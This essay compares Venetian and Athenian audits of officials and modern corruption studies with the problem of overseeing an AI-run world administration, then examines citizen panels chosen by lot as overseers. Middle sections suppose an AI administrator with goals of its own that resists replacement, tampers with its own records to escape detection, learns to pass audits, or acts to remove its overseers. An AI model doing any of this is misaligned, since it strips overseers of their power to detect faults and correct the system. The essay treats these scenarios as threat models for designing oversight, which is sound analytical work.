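Loredan was the first doge to take office knowing that inquisitors would examine him. He would have sworn the yearly oath before the Ten almost twenty times. He led Venice through the war against the League of Cambrai, an alliance of the pope, France, the Holy Roman Emperor and other powers that came close to destroying the republic. In his later years the sale of public offices was common, and he is said to have used his influence to obtain titles and posts for his children and other relatives.

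While Loredan was dying in June 1521, his children moved furniture and other objects from the ducal apartment to their own house, and kept his death secret for several hours. They may only have been clearing out the family's belongings before the next doge arrived, but they also had a good opportunity to put things beyond an investigator's reach. The Athenians had guarded against this danger by barring an official from giving away his property before his audit.

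The inquisitors found against the family, although Carlo Contarini, one of the best advocates of the time, defended it. The heirs reportedly had to pay 9,500 ducats, which was nine and a half times the fine for illegal travel and equal to 38 years of the 250-ducat annuity that Loredan's younger brother had under their father's will. It was also nearly a third of the roughly 30,000 ducats that worshippers had donated to build the church of Santa Maria dei Miracoli, a fund Loredan had helped to administer in 1480.

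Counting Barbarigo, 46 doges died between September 1501 and the end of the republic. Loredan's inquiry is the only clear case of a financial penalty, and Barbarigo's is the only other inquiry that Da Mosto mentions. Da Mosto was writing a short introduction to an archive, not a complete list, so there could well have been other fines. The safest conclusion is that at least one inquiry in 46 led to a penalty, which is a minimum and not an estimate of the true rate.

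The inquiry raised an insignificant amount of money. If all 46 families had paid as much as the Loredans, the total would have been 437,000 ducats over 288 years, or about 1,500 ducats a year.

Political revenge is a more plausible explanation. Loredan had held power for two decades, rival families had encouraged some of the scandals of his last years, and historians have suspected that opponents staged the trial. But the family does seem to have had something to answer for. An inquiry that serves a dead man's enemies can still reach the right result, as Athenian audits sometimes did when a political rival brought the charge. It is harder to tell whether the size of the fine reflected what Loredan had done or how many people resented him.

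Although both bodies started work when a doge died, the inquiry's main purpose was probably not to tell the correctors which rules to change, at least in the best-known cases. The vote of 27 September 1501 came only a week after Barbarigo's death, and the magistracy that would investigate him did not exist until that reform. In 1605 the Council withdrew Grimani's privilege in the same month that he died. The correctors did not need a formal investigation to learn that a doge had travelled too much or behaved like a king, because such conduct was public. An inquiry would have been more useful for finding hidden breaches, such as gifts, but the correctors might not have been able to act on its findings until the next vacancy.

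The evidence for deterrence is weak. The threat did not stop Loredan from favouring his relatives, and Corner did the same a century later. If fifteen of the 46 doges seriously broke their oaths and only one family paid, the chance of a penalty was about 7 per cent. An offence worth more than about 630 ducats was then profitable, even for a doge who minded his heirs' losses as much as his own. Other doges may have behaved better because they feared for their families, but no one can count the gifts they refused.

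The inquiry probably mattered most because it gave the Venetians a penalty they could use for ordinary misconduct. Before 1501 they could rebuke a doge or ask the Ten to remove him, but had few options in between. Fining a sitting doge meant confronting the man who presided over every council, possibly during a war. After his death they could punish him without weakening the government, and his family would dispute the fine with the inquisitors while a new doge ruled.

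## Can a later audit deter an official with nothing to lose?

The Venetian inquisitors could not punish a dead doge, so they fined his heirs. An audit deters misconduct when $pL > G$, where $p$ is the probability of detection, $L$ is the official's loss if caught and $G$ is his gain. The doge's own loss was zero. An official in that position gains from misconduct whenever $G$ is above zero, even if he is certain that auditors will discover everything.

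The difficulty begins before the loss reaches zero. Rearranging the rule gives the chance of punishment that a city needs:

$$p > \frac{G}{L}.$$

If an official can gain 1,000 ducats from misconduct and would lose 10,000 if caught, the chance of being caught must exceed 10 per cent to deter him. If he would lose only 2,000, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. If he would lose 1,000 or less, even certain punishment would not outweigh the gain. The Athenian tenfold penalty therefore deterred only men with property the city could seize.

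An official may have nothing to lose at an audit because he is poor, because he dies or flees before it, or because he expects to be ruined anyway. A treasurer who has already stolen enough to lose everything at his audit loses nothing more by emptying the chest, so he may become more dangerous as the audit approaches.

### A term with no next one

The post itself, with its salary, its standing and the prospect of another term, is usually much of what a serving official has to lose. Dismissal threatens him less as his term runs out, since with a month left he would lose only a month's pay. Economists call this the last-period problem. A city that requires rotation by barring reappointment deliberately puts every official in his last period from the day he starts.

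The classic remedy is to make the end of the job worth more. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying police and other enforcers enough, and checking their work enough, to make honesty attractive. The way to find the right pay is to start from the last period and work backwards. Suppose that an official could earn $V$ elsewhere, that somebody offers him a bribe $b$ in his final year, and that taking it carries a chance $p$ of dismissal without that year's pay $W_2$. If he keeps the bribe either way, he stays honest when

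$$p(W_2 - V) \ge b.$$

If an official is offered a bribe of 1,000 and has a one-in-four chance of being dismissed for taking it, his final year has to pay 4,000 more than he could earn elsewhere to deter him. The year before needs little or no extra pay, because a one-in-four chance of losing that 4,000 already offsets the bribe. The extra money therefore belongs at the end of his career, for instance in a pension that he forfeits if an audit goes against him. If the pension starts after the audit, he also still has something to lose after his last day.

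A bond has the same effect at the official's expense. He deposits 4,000 on taking office and gets it back when he passes his audit. This saves the city money but excludes anyone who cannot raise the deposit, much as Solon's law reserved the treasurership of Athena for the richest class. Whoever holds the bond must be trustworthy. A city that can keep the money of every man it convicts has a reason to convict honest ones, which raises $q$, the chance of punishing the innocent. The bond also has to match the temptation, which is impossible when the office controls more wealth than any candidate could deposit.

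A city could instead conceal the end of the term. If a post continues each month with probability $c$, an official can always expect another $c/(1-c)$ months, which is nine months when $c$ is 90 per cent. He never reaches a month he knows to be his last. But he cannot plan work that takes longer than he expects to stay.

Brazil's towns provide a good test of how much the last term matters. A constitutional amendment of 1997 let mayors run for a second consecutive term, after which they had to sit out a term before returning, much as Venetian officials did under the *contumacia*. For most mayors who were in their second term between 2001 and 2004, that term was the last. Only 12 per cent won again in 2008, and only 9 per cent ran for higher office.

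Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. They used federal audits of 496 municipalities that the government had picked by lot, and added up the money involved in rigged contracts, inflated invoices and diversion of funds. In one town, Itapetinga, officials advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time. First-term mayors stole 27 per cent less, as a share of the audited funds, than second-term mayors. In a town with average federal transfers of 2 million dollars, the difference came to about 55,000 dollars.

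Voters rather than a lottery decided which mayors got a second term, so first-term and second-term mayors might have differed in other ways. Ferraz and Finan looked at towns where the incumbent had barely won or barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. Second-term mayors still stole more in each comparison. They concede that learning to steal on the job may explain part of the gap, but it would not explain why the gap depended so much on local conditions. In towns with a public prosecutor or local media, first-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election cut the stolen share by nine percentage points.

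The result for prosecutors suggests that an official in his last term can still have much to lose. A mayor who cannot stand again has no reason to fear the voters, but a court can still take his money or imprison him after he leaves office.

Ferraz and Finan explain the mayors' behaviour with a model in which some mayors are honest and others corrupt, and voters cannot tell which is which. A corrupt mayor always steals in his second term, but he behaves well in his first if the money on offer is worth less to him than a second term. A second term is worth $\delta(\mu + E)$, where $\mu$ is what he expects to steal in it, $E$ is his enjoyment of office and $\delta$ discounts the future. Suppose that the amount on offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that $E$ is 20 and that $\delta$ is 0.9. A second term is then worth $0.9 \times (50 + 20) = 63$, so he behaves well in his first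 term 63 per cent of the time.

The prospect of stealing later is part of what keeps him honest at first. If theft were impossible in the second term only, that term would be worth just 18 to him, and he would resist temptation only 18 per cent of the time in his first. A check that covers only the last period can therefore make behaviour in earlier periods worse.

### How much a coming audit changes conduct

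An official who knows that an audit is coming should steal less if he has something to lose. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested this in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, villagers learned before building started that an audit was certain.

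To measure the theft, Olken had engineers dig ten sample holes in each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The missing money was the gap between the estimated cost of the road and what the village reported spending. Some sand blows off the trucks even when everyone is honest, so Olken also built four short test roads to find the normal rate of loss.

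In the villages with no special warning, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the villages expecting an audit. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one way of comparing villages within the same area reduced the gap from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, too small to rule out chance. The estimates that included culverts and retaining walls varied less. Olken settled on an effect of about eight points.

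The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the amount of money that went missing. Some villages had an audit both during and after construction, and others only after the engineers had finished measuring. The amount missing did not differ significantly between the two groups, although auditors had not yet corrected anything in the second group by the time of the measurements.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because punishment was not certain. The auditors reported something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but most of it was poor paperwork. In 38 per cent the village had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17 per cent receipts were incomplete. These findings were suspicious but not enough to convict anybody. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read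 out their findings at a public meeting. The audits had most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. The estimates implied that only about 6 per cent would go missing in those villages, which fits the rule, since their heads had a post to lose.

Some officials also sought gains the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. About 30 per cent of all households had such work. Olken considers whether officials hired relatives because the relatives worked harder, but thinks the evidence leans towards favouritism.

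Olken also tried to increase scrutiny by villagers. Assistants handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 15 people, or 40 per cent. Total missing spending did not fall measurably. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise give the forms to their supporters.

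Brazil's audit lottery, the source of Ferraz and Finan's reports, shows what happens after an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities between 2003 and early 2015. In each round, the government drew the towns in public alongside the national lottery and sent ten to fifteen auditors to each for a week or two. A town's chance of selection over a mayor's term ranged by state from 8.6 per cent in Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro.

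The lottery drew some towns twice, so Avis and colleagues could compare towns undergoing a second audit with towns undergoing their first, which differed only by chance. The towns with an earlier audit had 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption, but no less ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicines. Avis and colleagues think mayors revised their estimate of the risk, since they could not know how many lotteries the government would hold. Mayors seem to have learned from their neighbours too. For each neighbouring town with a past audit, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent where there was a local AM radio station, and hardly at all where there was none.

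### Deterring, removing and informing

Corruption may fall after an audit because officials fear punishment, because voters removed the corrupt ones, or because better candidates stood. Avis and colleagues tried to separate these explanations, which matters because fear would not restrain an official with nothing to lose.

The effect of fear can be isolated by looking at mayors who were audited twice in the same term, because voters had no chance to replace them between audits. In the second audit, corruption was 12.7 per cent lower than in comparable towns, with no significant difference between first-term and second-term mayors. Among mayors who had won re-election after an audit, corruption was 14.9 per cent lower. This left only about two points attributable to voters removing corrupt mayors, though the margin of error was wide enough for removal to have mattered much more.

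Avis and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model, in which 72 per cent of the total reduction came from what they call legal discipline. The term is broader than it sounds, covering any harm to a mayor other than lost votes, such as a damaged reputation. An audit added half a percentage point to the chance that a town would later see a police operation or a mayor's conviction, a 20 per cent increase from a low base. If that added risk were all a mayor had to fear, the audit would deter him only if he stood to lose 200 times what he gained. A mayor who had stolen a lot would have faced a larger increase in risk, and a conviction barred him from office for at least five years. Even so, mayors probably overestimated the danger or feared something besides the courts.

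In simulations, a 10 per cent increase in the chance of an audit cut corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors. The risk of losing the next election thus accounts for some of the deterrent, but second-term mayors, who had no next election, still had enough to lose for audits to work on them.

An audit can help remove an official even if it did not deter him. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the timing of the same lottery to compare towns where voters learned the auditors' findings before the 2004 municipal elections with towns where they voted first. Publication before the election cut the chance of re-election by seven percentage points for mayors whose audits listed two corrupt acts, and by almost fourteen for those with three. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger showed the report on a large screen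 in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In towns with a station, a clean report raised a mayor's chance of re-election by seventeen points, presumably because people had expected worse. Audits that clear honest officials thus let voters keep them, which punishment alone does not do.

Neither use of the findings depends on what the official stands to lose. Voters can dismiss a mayor who does not care about keeping the job, as long as somebody discovers what he did and a better candidate is available. This is closer to Mansbridge's selection model than to the sanctions model. If AI systems ran the administration of a world authority, how much an audit could achieve would depend on the same distinction.

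### What an AI administrator could lose

An AI system has no house, children or citizenship for a court to take. An overseer could still switch it off, replace it, retrain it or withdraw its permissions. Whether any of these counts as a loss under the deterrence rule depends on how the system chooses its actions. If it chooses each action to suit the task, regardless of what will happen to it afterwards, $L$ is zero and switching it off is more like a repair than a penalty.

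A system with goals that extend beyond the task is different. It would have something to lose even if it felt nothing, because a replacement would probably stop pursuing those goals. Companies do not feel pain either, but their managers respond to fines. Deterrence requires only that the prospect of a penalty change the system's choices, whether or not the system is conscious.

Even then, replacement may be a weak threat. Suppose that an honest system has an 85 per cent chance of being retired within a year, because a newer one is available, and a dishonest one has a 90 per cent chance. The condition $(p-q)L > G$ now requires a loss more than twenty times the gain, because honesty lowers the chance of retirement by only 5 percentage points. To make replacement a deterrent, an overseer would have to keep honest systems in service for longer, or promise them something else on retirement, such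 as preserving them or carrying out some of their preferences. Such a promise would serve the same purpose as a pension for human officials.

Another problem is that one AI system might run as thousands of copies, each handling different permits and budgets. Deleting one copy would do little harm to goals that the others share, so the threat would have to cover them all. But switching them all off might halt the whole administration, including pensions and food deliveries. The Council of Ten rarely used its severest penalties on a doge, and an overseer might be just as reluctant to order a complete shutdown.

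A larger loss also gives an official more reason to hide misconduct. If he has already broken the rules and can reduce his chance of punishment from $p$ to $p'$ by tampering with the evidence, tampering is worth $(p - p')L$ to him, where $L$ is the loss. Cutting the chance from 40 to 20 per cent is worth 2,000 when the loss is 10,000, and 20,000 when the loss is 100,000. Leonardo Loredan's children may have reasoned this way when they cleared the ducal apartment. Tampering could take little effort for an AI system with access to its own records, so giving it more to lose without protecting those records might make matters worse.

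Experiments could show whether threats affect an AI system, but they are easy to misread. A language model learns from human writing, in which people who face threats usually give in, plead or fight back. It might therefore imitate them when a prompt contains a threat, even with no goal of its own at risk. A better test would vary the chance of a penalty and its size separately, as Olken varied the chance of an audit. If a model's misconduct fell consistently as the product of the two rose, in settings it had no reason to recognise as tests, deterrence would be a reasonable explanation. If the model responded only to alarming wording, an overseer could not rely on the effect.

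### Blame, rights and promises

The philosopher John Danaher describes a different obstacle, which he calls a retribution gap. When a machine does serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. But the machine is not a suitable target, and its makers may not have intended or foreseen the act. Without a proper target, people may demand punishment for whoever is nearest.

This is a strong argument against punishing AI systems for the sake of justice, but it does not show that penalties would be useless. Desert depends on whether the offender was to blame, while deterrence requires only an agent whose conduct depends on what it expects to happen. The Athenians do not seem to have separated the two, since making a man repay ten times what he had stolen both gave him what he deserved and warned the next treasurer. An AI system, however, might respond to penalties without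 deserving them, or deserve blame, if it were the right kind of agent, without responding to any penalty.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems with goals of their own had some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. Without any rights, such a system has little to gain from cooperation and little to lose from a fight, because its owners can take whatever it produces and switch it off when they like. If it could earn and keep something by working honestly, it would have a reason to protect the arrangement.

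Property and contracts would raise $L$ above zero, and continuing trade would give the system future gains to lose. The proposal resembles Becker and Stigler's extra pay and has some of the same limits. Property gives a system something to lose only if money can serve its goals, and the potential loss must be large compared with the temptation. A system that trades legal research for computing time might gain more from next year's contracts than from cheating this year. An administrator that controls the world's budget could take far more than any salary an authority might offer it.

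Promises to an AI system also have to be credible. If the authority could cancel the system's property whenever it became inconvenient, an honest system would face nearly the same loss as a dishonest one, and $p-q$ would be small. To make the promise credible, somebody, perhaps an independent court, would need the power to enforce it against the authority. That court would then be protecting the wealth of the administrator it was supposed to help control. This seems acceptable for a system with a narrow job and modest earnings. For a system that runs a world government, I expect the risk of adding to its power to outweigh the deterrence the stake could provide.

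### Penalties on somebody else

When an official has nothing to lose, a city can penalise people he cares about or people who had some control over him. Venice did the first when it fined a doge's heirs. If a doge valued his heirs' money at a fraction $a$ of his own, the rule became

$$p\,aL > G,$$

so a man who cared half as much about their losses needed twice the fine. A doge without close family, or one who disliked his heirs, was out of reach. The heirs themselves had little power to prevent what he did, so the fine mostly fell on people who could not have stopped him.

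Today the obvious parties to fine are the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that operate them. Fining them would deter an AI system only if the system cared what happened to them. But unlike a doge's children, developers and operators have a great deal of control over the conduct being punished. Developers decide how to train and test a system, and operators decide which permissions to give it and how closely to watch it. The fine is meant to deter their carelessness, and the deterrence rule applies to them in the ordinary way.

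A later penalty also has its usual limit here, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a developer worth 100 billion dollars could spend 1.5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the disaster would cost the world 2 trillion. The safeguard would save the world 20 billion on average but the company only 1 billion, because bankruptcy caps the company's losses. A company that counted only its own money would therefore not buy it. A compulsory bond or insurance policy could not remove the cap entirely, because no insurer could cover the largest losses either.

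A world authority would face a further difficulty, because it would have to fine a supplier that its own administration depended on and might not be able to replace quickly. For both reasons, checking a developer's safeguards before a disaster is likely to do more than threatening to fine the developer afterwards.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

The White House and six AI companies agreed on checks of this kind in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. The companies monitor their models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of the company's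 board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord is not a law, and it creates neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Two auditors could therefore examine similar systems in different ways and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. Athens drew its auditors by lot, so an official could not pick a friendly one. Without an appointing body, a developer's choice of auditor matters much more, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the weak incentives that Stigler warned about.

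Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune* on 6 November, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair. Olken tested the Indonesian auditors by comparing their scores with those of his own engineers, who had inspected the same villages. The two sets of scores rose and fell together, which suggested that the auditors were not simply taking bribes. A practical way to check AI auditors would be to have a second team examine a sample of the systems they had passed and compare the results.

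The penalty for a bad report under the accord is also unclear. In Indonesia the auditors' findings had consequences because the whole village heard them, and in Brazil because voters and prosecutors could use them. The effect of a report that went only to a board committee would depend on whether the directors were willing to act against their own company's interests.

### What an audit does without deterrence

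Even when an audit cannot deter an official, it can find harm that someone can often undo. Athenian courts could strike down a decree even after its proposer was no longer liable. An overseer could likewise cancel a permit that an AI system had wrongly granted, or correct a budget it had divided unfairly, without deciding whether the system was to blame.

For this purpose the timing of an audit matters far more than it does for deterrence. A man who fears a large fine may behave well even if it comes in a year's time, but a harmful decision goes on doing damage until somebody notices it. If audits take place every $T$ days and each has a chance $d$ of detecting a fault, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts on average

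$$T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

days. With yearly audits that catch half of all faults, that is about 548 days. With monthly audits of the same quality it is 45. The Athenian final audit would be a poor model here, and the accounts that officials submitted in every prytany would be a better one.

An audit can also change how the next official behaves, as the Venetian correctors did by revising the oath. With AI, the correction could reach further because copies of one system share the same faults. If auditors found a fault in one copy, the developer could correct every copy at once, whereas the Athenians could not correct all 700 magistrates by examining one.

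A developer who trains the next system on the auditors' findings may produce one that is better at passing audits. Avis and colleagues considered the same worry about Brazilian mayors. They found no sign that audited mayors had switched to another kind of theft or moved spending to sectors where theft was harder to find. This is reassuring, but the mayors could not predict which programmes the auditors would examine. In Java, where officials knew what to expect, more jobs went to relatives. An overseer who wanted honest results would do well to withhold some of the tests from the developer.

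None of these uses of an audit works against an irreversible act. In Antiphon's story of the missing tribute, nine of the ten treasurers had been executed before the truth came out. If an administration released a dangerous pathogen or started a war, auditors could report accurately on the harm but be unable to undo it. The worst case would be an act that removed the overseers, because nobody would be left to find the harm or replace the system. Acts of this kind need somebody's consent beforehand, much as the doge of Venice could not open a letter unless his councillors were present.

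## Randomly selected citizens as overseers of AI and of a world authority

If an AI-run administration must obtain consent before an irreversible act, someone has to be in a position to give or refuse it. Elected politicians and professional regulators could do this, but other people can help or harm their careers. Athens left its final verdicts to citizens picked by lot on the morning of the trial. A few modern governments also pick people by lot to scrutinise officials, and what happened to their reports is a fair guide to what a similar body could do for a world authority.

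### Grand juries in California and a permanent council in Belgium

California has had grand juries since its first constitution of 1849–50, according to Contra Costa Superior Court, and each county must draw one at least once a year. They can indict people for crimes, but they also investigate cities, school districts and county departments, and in that role Californians call them civil grand juries. A jury normally has 19 members, who serve for a year.

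California's Penal Code (FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, 2026 text) requires the jury to meet the person or body it is investigating unless the court thinks a meeting would do harm. The jury must also send an agency the relevant part of its report two working days before publication. Officials must then reply, and El Dorado County's *Reports and Responses* lists deadlines of 60 days for elected officers and 90 for the governing bodies of public agencies. Officials must answer each finding separately, give reasons where they disagree, and state what they have done about each recommendation.

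A civil grand jury cannot make officials do more than reply. In 2024–25 the Fresno County Civil Grand Jury looked at how school boards trained their elected members in the Brown Act, the state law on open meetings. A jury had raised the same issue twenty years earlier, and the official reply had claimed "considerable progress" in recent months. The new jury quoted that exchange to show that the problem had continued. This is only one county, but the cause is probably general, since all 19 members leave after a year and the next jury can investigate something else. The duty to reply did at least leave a written claim that a later jury could check.

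These juries are less independent than selection by lot suggests. California Courts reports that some judges help recruit jurors and guide them throughout the year, while others only swear them in and approve their reports. Jurors get legal advice from the county's lawyers and the district attorney, whose offices they might want to investigate. According to *A Guide to Civil Grand Juries in California*, many counties also require a minimum number of hours a week, which may keep out people with full-time jobs.

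A permanent body is better placed to follow up. In February 2019 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, created a Citizens' Council. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) ranks the council as the region's third democratic institution, beside the parliament and the executive. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) reports that the first council had 24 members, who were to rotate out over eighteen months. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, but its parliament can pass laws.

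The council chooses subjects and convenes temporary citizens' assemblies, but does not write policy itself. Assembly members hear experts and draft recommendations. In the original plan, set out in newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), each assembly would have 25 to 50 people chosen by lot, and the council would consist of people who had already sat in one. Members of parliament and the responsible minister discuss the recommendations with the assembly and must then say whether and how they will carry them out. The council monitors the follow-up.

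In January 2023, for example, the council chose the integration of migrants as a subject after a proposal from the public. According to *You can never do enough for integration*, parliament was to publish its opinion on the assembly's recommendations that November and later discuss a report on their implementation with the members. There were six assemblies in the first five years, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*.

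Ostbelgien's politicians have to face the same citizens twice, which makes it more awkward to give a vague promise. But they can still refuse the citizens' recommendations, and the model depends on a parliament that wanted it. An administration that had not asked for overseers might treat their recommendations the way Fresno's school boards seem to have treated the ones they received.

### Panels for the whole world and for AI

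In 2021 a group of organisations held a citizens' assembly for the whole planet. They used a NASA map of population density to draw 100 points on the globe by lot. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that they then looked for a community organisation near each point to recruit through. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported the intended mix of participants: 60 per cent from Asia, 17 per cent from Africa, half women, and 70 per cent living on ten dollars a day or less.

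In 2021, 98 people met online in the Global Assembly to discuss how humanity should deal with the climate and ecological crisis. They joined 20 sessions, 68 hours in all, between 7 October and 18 December, according to the assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. More than fifty people supported them. Members presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November, and were still meeting a month after it closed. The UN and the British government, which hosted the summit, had backed the assembly, but no government was obliged to answer the declaration.

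A hundred people are also very few for a world of 7.9 billion, since each stands for 79 million others. If the lottery gives every person the same chance, a country of ten million has a member with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{7900}\right)^{100}\approx 12\%.$$

The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would raise the figure to 72 per cent. Most small countries would then have a participant, though a thousand people are too many for one discussion and would have to work in groups.

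Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The foreign ministry organised it and chose the subject. Agence Europe (2024) reported that 60 people took part after 16,000 invitations were sent. They met over three weekends and produced nine messages, the first of which was that AI should help workers without replacing them. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the process, describes the result as a vision, not a list of recommendations.

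The panel presented its messages to politicians and companies on 25 May, four days after the EU's governments had given final approval to the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Press Club Brussels reported that the citizens worried about AI's effect on the environment and about deepfakes, and that EU policy did not deal sufficiently with either. By then the panel could only point out this gap in the policy.

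The EPFL AI Center, a research centre at a Swiss university, ran a four-day assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. The Innovation in Politics Institute's account of the Belgian panel mentions that some big technology firms had begun their own participation projects. In 2023 Anthropic had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. OpenAI paid ten outside teams to test ways of collecting public views. Meta, with Stanford University, held forums in several countries on how chatbots should behave. The companies' exercises can improve a product, and Anthropic's went further than the Belgian panel because its results were used to train a model. But they are weak oversight, because the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

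### Quotas against equal chances

Most people invited to join a panel decline, and those who accept are not typical. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random, then choose the panel from the volunteers so that it meets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. This is a form of stratified selection.

The quotas conflict with the idea that everyone should have the same chance of selection. Suppose half the population has a degree, but 150 of 200 volunteers do. An equal lottery for 40 seats gives each volunteer a 20 per cent chance and produces about 30 graduates. If the quotas require 20 graduates and 20 others, a graduate's chance falls to 13 per cent and a non-graduate's rises to 40 per cent. No selection method that meets the quotas can avoid this gap, because it results from who volunteered.

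A selection method can avoid making volunteers' chances more unequal than the quotas require. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, compared two methods on data from ten real panels. The older one, which Britain's Sortition Foundation had used, filled seats one at a time, with each choice meant to avoid breaking a quota later. It gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In a pool of 1,727 people for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but the volunteers least likely to be chosen had at most 0.03 per cent.

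Their own method, Leximin, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool it gave everybody at least a 2.6 per cent chance. Finding even one panel that meets all the quotas can be very hard for a computer, so the program builds a collection of valid panels step by step, works out the fairest odds over that collection, and stops when no further panel would make the odds fairer. It then draws one panel from the collection using those odds.

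Leximin turned out to be easy to cheat. The organisers rely on what volunteers tell them about themselves, so in the example above, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises his chance from 13 to 39 per cent. With several quotas at once, someone who guesses which combination of traits the pool lacks may be able to make his selection certain. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose choosing the odds that minimise

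$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}.$$

If all chances are equal, the sum is 2. In the example it is $40/20 + 20/13.3 = 3.5$, the lowest value those quotas allow. Keeping the first term small limits what someone can gain by lying, and keeping the second small protects people whom the quotas disfavour. On real data the method did nearly as well on each goal as methods designed for that goal alone.

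de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, object that methods of this family spread all the odds over a small number of panels, so that some volunteers nearly always appear together. Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. The result is the same as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, though their program reaches it much faster. It coped with 78 of 86 real cases. Individual chances are less equal than under Leximin unless the organisers set targets for them, but nobody can easily predict who will sit, and that makes bribery harder. An overseer of a world authority would probably need that protection more than a panel on local transport does.

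### How many seats an outsider would win

Suppose that a company, a government or the administration itself has a hold over a fifth of the pool, through jobs, debts or loyalty. If the pool is large, the number of influenced members on a panel of 100 follows the binomial distribution, so the chance that they hold at least $m$ seats is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{100-k}.$$

They need 34 seats for a third and 51 for a majority. The table compares this with smaller panels.

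| Size of panel | Influenced members hold at least a third | They hold a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.5% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 8.9% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.07% | About 1 in 190 billion |

The draw therefore works very well against influence already in the pool if the panel is large. With a panel as small as Ostbelgien's council, the outsider would get a blocking third about one time in eleven.

These odds worsen when people can choose whether to serve. If a fifth of the population is under influence, and these people are three times as likely as others to accept an invitation, they make up 43 per cent of the pool. Their chance of a majority on a panel of 100 rises to about 6 per cent, and their chance of at least a third of the seats to 97 per cent. Quotas for age and education do not correct this, because no one can set a quota for people under influence.

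Compulsory service, as on a criminal jury, would bring the outsider's share of the pool back to a fifth. Requiring two thirds of the panel to approve a dangerous act would also protect against him. Even with 43 per cent of the pool, he would then win approval only about once in a million draws. But he could nearly always block an act he disliked, so the rule suits cases where doing nothing is safe.

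### Panels as a check and panels as rulers

The political theorist Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks that choosing people by lot can fight corruption in three ways. Powerful people cannot influence who is chosen. Members with no political career cannot hope for a lucrative job in the industry they are judging. Members also do not share the assumptions of the class that officials usually come from. Bribes and threats remain possible, but they are cruder than a hint about a future job and easier for the police to deal with.

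Bagg nevertheless opposes a legislature chosen by lot. Making laws means weighing many subjects against each other, which takes years to learn, and whoever taught the members would gain great influence over them. Shorter terms would make the members depend even more on their teachers.

He proposes citizen oversight juries, which would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private interest in approving a merger. Service would be compulsory. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, so no seemingly neutral expert would control what the jurors heard. An appeal could trigger a review, or the law could require one for every contract above a certain value. Depending on the law, the jury could cancel the decision or send it to judges for a closer look.

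The political theorist Hélène Landemore would let randomly selected assemblies make laws. She argues in part, in *Open Democracy* (2020), that people with different lives notice different problems, so a varied group can solve problems that a group of similar experts would miss. A representative sample is enough to provide that variety. Defenders of large bodies also cite a theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, which implies that if 101 members judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

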